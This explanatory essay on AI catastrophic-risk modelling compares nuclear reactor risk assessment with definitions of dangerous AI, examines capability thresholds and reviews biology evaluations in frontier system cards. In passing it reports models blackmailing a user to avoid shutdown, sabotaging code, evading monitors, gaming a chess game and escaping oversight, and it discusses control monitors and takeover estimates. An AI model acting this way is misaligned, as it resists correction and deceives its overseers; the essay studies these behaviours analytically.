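# When Every Frontier Model Passes the Capability Threshold: Risk Definitions That Combine Capability and Misalignment

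## Why some risk definitions require both misalignment and capability

Researchers who estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence have to define which AI models could cause one. Some require a model to be both misaligned and capable enough to do great harm. A misaligned model is disposed to pursue aims or take actions that its developers and users do not intend. Suppose an analyst applies this definition to ten frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. If only two are capable enough, she can rule out the other eight without knowing anything about their aims. If all ten are capable enough, the capability condition rules out none of them, and the classification depends on misalignment alone.

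The practice of defining a dangerous state short of catastrophe is older than AI. Nuclear engineers adopted it because they had to quantify the risk of a kind of disaster that has rarely happened.

### Core damage as a stand-in for deaths

Too few reactor accidents are on record to estimate their probability by counting them. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale application of the two diagrams PRA relies on, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works.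 A fault tree works backwards from a single failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

The arithmetic is simple, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains. Analysts add up the probabilities of all the failure sequences that lead from an initiating event to the same outcome, and multiply the sum by the frequency of that event. Over all initiating events this gives

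F = Σᵢ fᵢ × (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ)

where fᵢ is how often initiating event i happens in a year and pᵢⱼ is the probability that it leads to the outcome by sequence j. Take some invented figures. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and in one break out of 50 the back-up systems fail too, which contributes one accident in 50,000 years. If losses of outside power contribute another three in 50,000, the total is four in 50,000, or one in 12,500.

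Analysts sometimes carry this calculation all the way to deaths. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the work into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often an accident damages the reactor core, Level 2 how often radioactivity then escapes from the plant, and Level 3 what the escape does to people and land. Uncertainty grows with each level. Engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well, so Level 1 estimates are fairly tight, while Level 3 estimates depend on factors such as wind direction. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) says the NRC set working goals for events earlier in an accident because of this uncertainty and the labour of full Level 2 and Level 3 studies. If core damage is rare enough, the releases it could cause are rare too.

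The US goal is less than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The imaginary reactor above would just meet this goal. A fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the goal, would average one such event per century.

This figure is a stand-in for a health objective from 1986, under which nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer among people living nearby. EPRI puts that limit at two in a million per person per year, and its figures can be used to check the stand-in. If core damage happens as often as the goal permits, and every event causes a severe release that gives a nearby resident a 3 in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer, the resident's risk is three in 100 million per year, roughly 70 times below the health objective.

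The NRC's own papers describe the core-damage figure as an objective, although writers on AI sometimes describe it as a legal requirement. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, write that reactor designs must show a frequency below it. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, calls it a "subsidiary" objective dating from 1990, and quotes the Commission's instruction that staff should not use the safety goals to make specific licensing decisions. The position was broadly the same in late 2024, when White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, reported that such metrics had informed US decisions without being formal requirements, although the NRC was by then proposing to require one for new kinds of reactor.

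Travers also noted a drawback of making the figure a fundamental goal. For most plants, it could be stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve. Core damage is a surrogate end state, an intermediate event whose probability analysts estimate instead of the probability of the final catastrophe. Its value as a surrogate is limited by the accuracy of the estimate that connects core damage to the catastrophe.

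### An equivalent event for AI

An AI catastrophe on the scale that worries these researchers has no track record at all, so an AI counterpart to core damage has an obvious appeal. One candidate is the event that a developer deploys a misaligned model with dangerous capability. The wording is a construction, not a standard definition, though several published ones come close to it. Call the event S. For a single deployed model, let C mean that it has dangerous capability and M that it is misaligned. Then

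P(S) = P(C) × P(M | C)

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe | S) + P(catastrophe by other routes)

The second line plays the same role as Levels 2 and 3 in a reactor study. Its middle term corresponds to the 3 in 10,000 that EPRI could take from decades of accident research, but nobody has a comparable number for AI. The "other routes" include deliberate misuse of a model that behaves as its developer intended.

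In the first line, P(M | C) is the chance of misalignment among models that are already capable, which may differ from the chance among models in general. There is some evidence that it does. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, and found that reasoning both raised their capabilities and strengthened their misaligned motives.

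The same paper contains perhaps the closest published counterpart to the definition. It is about loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside effective human control and people find it very hard or impossible to regain that control. Huang and colleagues scored 13 frontier models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. A model that scores near zero on any factor therefore scores near zero overall, much as a model that fails either condition falls outside a two-condition definition. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. Some of that agreement comes from the design, since the researchers built every scenario from one aspect of each factor and counted a failure only when the model both completed the harmful objective and escaped the monitor. At the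 level of individual scenarios, the correlation was lower, at 0.57.

*SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking, states that loss of control requires an AI system to have both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, sorts the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* into means, motive and opportunity, terms borrowed from criminal investigation. It used these categories to judge whether AI agents inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This would be an intermediate event, serious in itself but still some distance from catastrophe.

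In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply the whole method used for reactors to AI, and they acknowledge the difficulties. An engineer can model a power grid as generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network cannot be divided into components like this. An AI system may also fail in a way that no analyst included in the tree. Assessors using their framework therefore estimate likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Jackson and colleagues attribute the trouble to classical PRA's assumption that analysts can list the main ways of failing in advance. Because the later steps are so obscure for AI, the surrogate is more tempting than it is for reactors, but also less reliable.

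### Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system

The main published example of the capability condition is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined "APS" systems as those with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people.

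The capability clause covers systems that "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" which, at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The best humans improve at these tasks slowly if at all, but the reference to "today's world" is ambiguous. The standard is fixed if "today" means April 2021, but it changes over time if "today" means the day somebody applies the definition. For example, a hacking skill that confers great power over undefended networks confers less once the defenders have comparable tools. Carlsmith himself called the standard imprecise, and noted that the link between performing a task and holding power can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

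He said he had deliberately set the threshold low enough to include some systems that might pose little threat, and he doubted that any good capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Such a threshold is most useful for ruling systems out, because a model below it is probably too weak to pose this kind of threat, while a model above it may or may not be dangerous, even if it is misaligned. Five years later, it is no clearer where the threshold should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its evidence gaps the level at which models would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards, and adds that capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has reached that level.

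Misalignment is absent from the definition of an APS system. It enters later, in an argument of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
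4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith used a procedure similar to that of reactor analysts. He gave each premise a probability, starting with about 65 percent for the first, and multiplied them to get roughly 5 percent for the whole chain. In May 2022 he raised that figure to more than 10 percent. The surrogate event described above falls around the third and fourth premises, when a developer has deployed a system that is both powerful and disposed to misuse its power.

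A misaligned model may be too weak to pose a serious risk. *SysAdmin* cites experiments in which AI agents that were losing at chess manipulated the game or disabled their opponent to force a win. This behavior showed a misaligned propensity, but it harmed no one in a contained experiment. Carlsmith included the capability clause in his definition to single out systems whose combined power-seeking would be worth taking seriously as a route to the disempowerment of humanity.

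The argument for also requiring misalignment is that a misaligned system is harder to stop after something goes wrong. Carlsmith argued that a capable system that does not seek power can still cause a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits that harm, and it will not resist when people step in to stop it. He drew a contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. A strategic system with bad objectives would try to avoid being stopped, and people might fail to contain it.

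This second argument explains why an aligned model would not try to take control, but it does not cover all AI catastrophes. A person with bad intentions can still use an aligned model to cause one. Definitions that require both misalignment and capability cover only the model's own conduct, so misuse belongs in other parts of a risk assessment.

### How safety frameworks use capability thresholds

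AI developers have built policies around the capability half of the definition. These published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model counts as dangerous, and link them to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in 2023. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and more companies have issued frameworks since.

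In each framework, the developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain capability. The developer names the capability in advance and tests its models for it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the example of a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Without safeguards, such a model might pose an unacceptable risk to society. Setting the threshold beforehand gives the developer time to prepare and makes it harder to decide under commercial pressure that the risk is tolerable.

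Developers could have tied their promises to something other than capabilities. Some proposals use training compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Others would limit the estimated risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Wasil and colleagues gave an illustrative limit for AI of a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum regards risk thresholds as the most directly linked to social harm but the hardest to put into practice, because AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failure modes of aircraft. Capability thresholds became the most common kind as a compromise between compute and risk thresholds.

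The drawback of this compromise is that two models above the same capability threshold can pose very different risks, depending on their propensities, their safeguards and who can use them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects that the frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risks that follow from them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in terms of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They argue that developers have tended to treat a capability score as the output of a risk model, when it is an input.

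## How the definition reduces to misalignment alone

A condition is saturated when every model under comparison meets it. If a definition requires both capability and misalignment, and the capability condition is saturated, the definition covers exactly the misaligned models. In practice, a few models usually fall below the capability threshold, so an analyst who wants to drop that condition needs to know how large the resulting error could be.

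### How much difference the capability condition can make

Imagine drawing one model at random from a list. With M for misalignment and C for capability above the line, as before, let D mean that both are true of the model. The surrogate event S happens when a developer deploys a model for which D is true. Each probability is a share of the list, so if 5 of 20 models are above the line, P(C) is 25 percent. The formula for S carries over:

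P(D) = P(C) × P(M | C)

Every misaligned model is either above the line or below it, which gives

P(M) = P(D) + P(M and not C)

The last term covers models that are misaligned but weak. There cannot be more of these than there are weak models altogether, and the weak models make up 1 − P(C) of the list. Therefore

0 ≤ P(M) − P(D) ≤ 1 − P(C)

The middle expression is the error an analyst makes if she ignores capability and counts misaligned models. If 98 percent of models pass the threshold, the error is at most two percentage points, however common misalignment is. If all of them pass, the error is zero and P(D) equals P(M).

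A capability condition that nearly every model meets can still matter a good deal when misalignment is rare. An error of two percentage points is small if 20 percent of models are misaligned, but large if only 3 percent are. If 980 of 1,000 models are above the capability threshold and 30 are misaligned, then in the worst case all 20 models below the threshold are among those 30. D is then true of only 10 models, and an analyst who ignored capability would overstate the number by a factor of three.

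### An example with 20 models

Suppose a small industry has 20 models, and an analyst surveys them on two dates. The same four models are misaligned both times.

| | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the capability line | 5 | 20 |
| Misaligned models | 4 | 4 |
| Models that are both | 1 | 4 |
| P(C) | 25% | 100% |
| P(M given C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(D) | 5% | 20% |
| Information in knowing C | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

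P(D) quadruples between the two dates because three more misaligned models have passed the capability threshold. Somebody who saw only this figure might conclude that developers had become worse at alignment, although alignment hasn't changed. After the later date, they are likely to make the opposite mistake and miss a real change in capability, because P(D) would stay at 20 percent even if developers made all 20 models twice or 100 times as capable. It can now change only if the number of misaligned models changes.

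The last row of the table uses Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer to a question is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a foregone conclusion has none. For a condition that is true of a share p of the models, the formula is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0.81 bits when p is 0.25 and zero when p is 1. Only part of that information bears on whether a model is in the dangerous class. On the earlier date the uncertainty about D is 0.29 bits, and learning whether a model is capable removes 0.11 of them on average. On the later date the uncertainty about D has grown to 0.72 bits, and learning whether a model is misaligned removes all of it, while learning about capability no longer removes any.

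This makes more work for the analyst. On the earlier date, she could run capability tests first, set 15 models aside and look for misalignment in the remaining five. On the later date, she has to look for it in all 20.

Huang and colleagues compared two real models whose situation resembles the one at the later date. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on their capability tests, but GPT-5.2 failed less often in the simulated loss-of-control cases. The researchers attribute the gap to how well each model evaded monitoring. Their score counts evasion as a separate factor, so two factors remain when capability is set aside. A definition reduces to misalignment alone only if capability and misalignment are its only conditions.

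### Why a fixed line makes a poor surrogate

Analysts estimate a surrogate because it is supposed to rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. For a single deployed model, the risk of catastrophe by this route is P(D) × P(catastrophe | D), where P(D) is the surrogate. While models are still crossing the capability threshold, growing capability raises both factors. Once they have all crossed it, further growth affects only P(catastrophe | D), so the surrogate does not reflect the change.

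Suppose, for illustration, that P(D) is 20 percent and that a model in that class has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk by this route is then 1 in 5,000. If developers improve their models until the chance is 1 in 100, the risk rises tenfold to 1 in 500, while P(D) stays at 20 percent. Core damage is a steadier surrogate because a reactor does not become more powerful every few months.

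An analyst could repair the calculation by re-estimating P(catastrophe | D) for each generation of models, but the surrogate was meant to make that difficult estimate unnecessary. The formula doesn't help her produce it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about a similar expression, which links an AI-caused catastrophe to permanent outcomes such as extinction. The expression is a probability identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are. It doesn't provide an estimate or show that one event causes the other.

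There are good reasons to expect the second factor to keep rising. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, describes several in its post *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* People use more capable models more heavily, give them wider access and supervise them less closely, because doing so raises productivity. More capable models are also better at sabotaging work unnoticed, escaping a company's control and taking power afterwards.

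The post estimates that an AI that triples the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover, if its developer made no special effort against hidden misalignment. The estimate rises to about 5 percent for an AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to 25 percent for one just able to automate it fully. A capability threshold at or below the lowest of these levels would put all three systems in the same class, although the estimates differ by a factor of 100. The post makes clear that these are guesses. They also include a rising chance that the system is misaligned, so P(catastrophe | D) accounts for only part of the increase.

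Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) separates the two factors more clearly. It assessed Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. To cause harm by any of the routes considered, the model would have to attempt a harmful action and succeed, and Anthropic estimated these separately. It concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than its predecessors, people were using it more autonomously, and its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. A surrogate reduced to misalignment alone would have indicated that risk had fallen.

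*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the analogy Anthropic used to explain the apparent contradiction. A careful, experienced mountaineering guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice does, presumably because clients follow the better guide up harder mountains. Anthropic's ratings are qualitative judgments about its own product, and it considered both the old and the new risk very low. The ratings are therefore evidence that risk and misalignment can move in opposite directions, but little evidence of how far apart they can get.

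### Misalignment that varies with capability

In the 20-model example, misalignment is equally common above and below the capability threshold. On the earlier date, one of the five capable models and three of the 15 weak models are misaligned. Among real models, the two rates may differ. If all four misaligned models had been among the five capable ones, P(D) would have been 20 percent from the start, but multiplying the overall rates of capability (25 percent) and misalignment (20 percent) would still have given 5 percent.

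The formula avoids this error because it uses the rate of misalignment among capable models. But that rate is often unknown, and independence is a convenient assumption. Jackson and colleagues criticise some cybersecurity methods for treating variables as independent or only weakly related. They see an advantage in Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend on which. Carlsmith had a related difficulty with his chain of premises. His final figure ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent when he used low and high estimates for each premise. Sampling from a range of probabilities narrowed the spread a little, but he noted that it missed some kinds of correlation.

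Full saturation removes this problem. If every model is above the threshold, the rate of misalignment among capable models equals the overall rate, so the analyst can use either in the multiplication. Misalignment may still depend on how far above the threshold a model is. Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become more likely as models get better at opaque reasoning, which people cannot read. Suppose that after the later survey, better opaque reasoning made two more of the 20 models misaligned. P(D) would rise from 20 to 30 percent. Greater capability would have caused the increase, but only the misalignment condition would reflect it, because every model already met the capability condition.

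D can therefore still respond to capability, but only indirectly, through any change in misalignment as models improve. The evidence on how misalignment changes is mixed. Reasoning strengthened misaligned motives in the Qwen models that Huang and colleagues compared, whereas Mythos Preview was both more capable and better aligned than its predecessors. The later Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's alignment tests, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. These few cases don't show a steady relationship between capability and misalignment, though one may exist.

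### When every model counts as misaligned

P(D) cannot exceed P(C), because a model has to be capable to be in the class. On the earlier date in the example, this capped P(D) at 25 percent, however loosely the analyst defined misalignment. Saturation removes that cap. If she then counts a model as misaligned whenever it has done something its developer did not intend, all 20 models will probably qualify, which would make P(D) 100 percent.

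Published findings make this outcome quite likely under a loose definition. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that a year earlier they had observed misaligned behavior in models from across the industry, including blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown. They add four newer kinds of failure, among them sabotaging code and assisting fraud. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, warns that such findings are easy to misread. Many come from experiments in which researchers gave a model conflicting instructions, threatened it with shutdown or left it an opportunity to escape oversight. A model that misbehaves in such a test is misaligned in some sense, but the test does not show that it has aims that would lead to a catastrophe.

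Legal drafting can be loose in the same way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions of loss of control, including one from a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress. That definition includes scenarios in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". On its own, that clause would seem to cover an ordinary software bug. Stix and her colleagues prefer to separate deviations, which people can contain fairly easily, from events that are very hard to contain or impossible to reverse.

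Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 takes the loose approach to an extreme and then compensates for it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report's definition, which applies "misaligned" to single computations inside a model rather than to the whole model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Every large model very likely performs some such computation, so a yes-or-no question about whether a model is misaligned would always get the answer yes.

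Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it has reason to expect from misalignment it does not know about, and widespread misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, it considers the probability, the expected harm, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, the company rates the probability of known misalignment as high because it has observed examples. Its conclusion that the risk from known misalignment is low must therefore rest on the expected harm and the effectiveness of safeguards.

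A strict definition of misalignment gives the opposite result. In April Anthropic said it did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals. If M requires such goals, D was false of that model on Anthropic's assessment. If M requires only an occasional objectionable action, D was true, assuming the model was above the capability line. After saturation, the wording of M can therefore move P(D) from zero to 100 percent, and capability measurements don't narrow that range. Uncertainty about M also carries over in full to D. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

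### Saturation at one date and over time

A capability condition that doesn't distinguish between the models available now can still be worth testing again later. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which many AI researchers drew up, described current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control and quoted the International AI Safety Report's finding of a "broad consensus" on the point. If so, C was false of every model, so it didn't distinguish between models then either.

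In practice, however, analysts could rule out this kind of catastrophe without settling any questions about alignment, because C was false for every model and so D was too. They also had a reason to repeat their capability tests, since the next model might pass the threshold.

Once every frontier model has passed a fixed capability threshold, all later ones will pass too, provided each is at least as capable as the last. Further capability tests then cannot change the classification. P(C) for frontier models would stay at zero, rise while they crossed the threshold, and then stay at 100 percent. A fixed threshold is informative only during the rise, which may be short if capabilities are growing fast.

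This reduction assumes that the capability threshold is fixed. On one reading of Carlsmith's definition, the threshold depends on the state of the world, so better defences could raise it above the capabilities of existing models. The capability condition might then distinguish between models again, even if every model had met it the year before.

Stix and colleagues describe something close to permanent saturation. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. A loss of control would then require only a catalyst. They argue that the best available response would be to keep the catalyst from ever taking effect, through monitoring, limits on deployment and emergency plans. They count misalignment as one catalyst, but also include malfunctions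 that involve no misalignment, and suggest these might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. On their account, a society that tracked only misalignment after saturation would miss part of the danger.

### Objections to calling this a collapse

Even when every frontier model passes the capability threshold, a dangerous model is still one that is both capable and misaligned. "Misaligned" does not come to mean "capable and misaligned" just because the same models fit both descriptions. Similarly, oxygen doesn't explain why one warehouse burned down and another did not, since it was present in both, but lowering the oxygen level can still protect a computer room from fire. A developer could likewise make a misaligned model less dangerous by removing one of its skills, and a definition of danger as misalignment alone would not explain why that worked. The full definition is therefore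 still the right one for explaining danger and finding ways to reduce it, but saturation makes it useless for comparing models and following a trend, which is what a surrogate is for.

Defenders of safety frameworks answer that developers never introduced thresholds to rank models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes capability thresholds as triggers for additional safety measures. On this view, a threshold still works as planned when every frontier model has crossed it, because every frontier developer must then apply the safeguards it promised.

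This is a fair defence of using the threshold to start obligations, but a threshold can trigger them only once. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out the capability level at which a model would exceed it and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Those safeguards suit a model near that capability level. A much stronger model might exceed the acceptable risk even with all of them in place, and the threshold it passed long ago would not trigger additional ones.

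Thresholds have also been used, to some extent, for ranking. Anthropic's first policy sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, each with stricter precautions than the one before. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, interprets these levels as an ordinal measure of catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. An ordinal measure ranks models without showing how far apart they are, and it can't rank them if they are all at the same level.

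The remaining objection is that many models are still below the capability threshold. Most models are older or smaller than the leading ones, and P(C) depends on which models are counted. Adding 180 weak models to the 20 strong ones in the example lowers P(C) from 100 percent to 10 percent. Learning whether a model meets C then provides an average of 0.47 bits of information. A regulator deciding which models to supervise could use the condition to exempt nine out of ten. Developers can also use it to choose a weaker model to monitor a powerful one, which is one way to control the powerful model. Redwood Research describes "trustedness evaluations", which help to identify models that are too limited in certain abilities, such as opaque reasoning, to be plausible schemers.

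This objection succeeds for anyone whose list includes weak models, but it does not help an analyst choosing among the 20 strong ones, which could do the most harm. A new model can also trail the leader and still be well above a threshold that both have passed. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than the existing Claude Fable 5. Small models improve too, so a fixed threshold that exempts 180 models this year will probably exempt fewer of their successors.

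## Which thresholds frontier models have crossed

As of December 2026, some capability thresholds have been crossed by all frontier models, others by only some models, and others by none. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Readers can easily mistake a precaution in a system card for proof that the model has a dangerous ability.

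### Crossed, not ruled out, or saturated

When a developer reports that a model has crossed a threshold, it has concluded that the model has the ability in question. When the developer reports that it cannot rule out a crossing, it has found the model too capable to declare below the threshold, but has not shown that the model has the ability. A test is saturated when models score so high that the test can no longer measure further gains, but those models may still not have crossed the threshold the test is used to assess.

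If the developer is right about a crossing, the capability condition C is true of that model. In the other two cases, C is unknown, and developers usually apply safeguards as though it were true, because mistakenly clearing a dangerous model would be worse than restricting a safe one.

When models saturate a test, developers often can no longer rule out that those models have crossed a threshold. Many tests are useful mainly for showing that a model is below the threshold, since a model that fails a simple task is unlikely to manage the much harder one in the threshold. Passing the simple task is much weaker evidence that a model can do the harder one. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model saturated many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic relied more on performance trends, which it called noisy, and on its staff's impressions, which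 it called subjective.

The precautions began a year earlier, in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Counting all these cases as crossings would have set P(C) at 100 percent for models whose developers did not know whether C was true.

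### Help for novices with known biological weapons

Anthropic's lower biology threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level similarly covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.

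The evidence on CB-1 was mixed for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the threshold for notable capability on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.94. It also answered 57 percent of questions correctly on a virology test where experts averaged 22 percent. More than a dozen specialists rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much the model would help someone develop a weapon. The median rating was 2, meaning that it would save an expert meaningful time. Anthropic considers a median of 2 or more a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability.

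A trial with human participants gave a less alarming result. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Some had only the internet, while others worked with a Claude model. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The six who had only the internet wrote significantly worse protocols than the Mythos Preview group. In five further runs, the model worked without a biologist but with a wider set of tools, and averaged 4.0 failures. This suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one written with Mythos Preview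 had two critical failures. Anthropic would have called the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged below 1.8.

These groups were small, and conditions varied. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those who later used its successor, perhaps because they had four days to finish instead of three. The participants also knew far more biology than the people CB-1 is about, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out. The trial is decent evidence that Mythos Preview improves written plans, but much weaker evidence about whether someone with an undergraduate degree could make a weapon.

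In April, Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed CB-1, and applied the safeguards anyway. By September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

OpenAI still describes its equivalent rating as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with experts on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra refused many questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer.

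| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three tests, or two without the adjustment for refusals. The adjusted figures are deliberately an upper limit, since a model that refuses a question might not have known the answer. OpenAI also thinks the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. It says further laboratory studies with human participants could change the High rating.

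The rating nevertheless no longer distinguishes between OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, and later did the same for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the less capable models in Astra's family. According to OpenAI's published scores, Sol and Luna each passed only two of the four tests.

Such a rating can depend heavily on judgment. In August 2025 OpenAI said it would treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. If the report is accurate, GPT-5 went back below the threshold within months, although its knowledge of biology probably changed much less than the company's assessment of it.

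### Help with new biological weapons

The next level up covers weapons that do not yet exist. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold applies to models that could significantly help capable groups, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level in biology applies to models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Neither company has reported that a model meets its higher threshold.

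Anthropic would have treated a top rating of 4 for Mythos Preview from at least a third of its specialists as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability, but none gave that rating. Several criticised the model's scientific judgment, including its preference for complicated approaches over simple ones that would work and its failure to challenge bad assumptions. In a separate trial, ten PhD biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

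Mythos Preview came closer to leading experts on a narrower task. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 skilled people a problem in predicting and designing the function of genetic sequences. On average, the model did better than three-quarters of them on both parts of the problem, but it did not match the best person on either. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

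The judgment has since become less certain. Anthropic held that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, released in November, thezvi quotes the graders' estimate that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model is below CB-2, but objects that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

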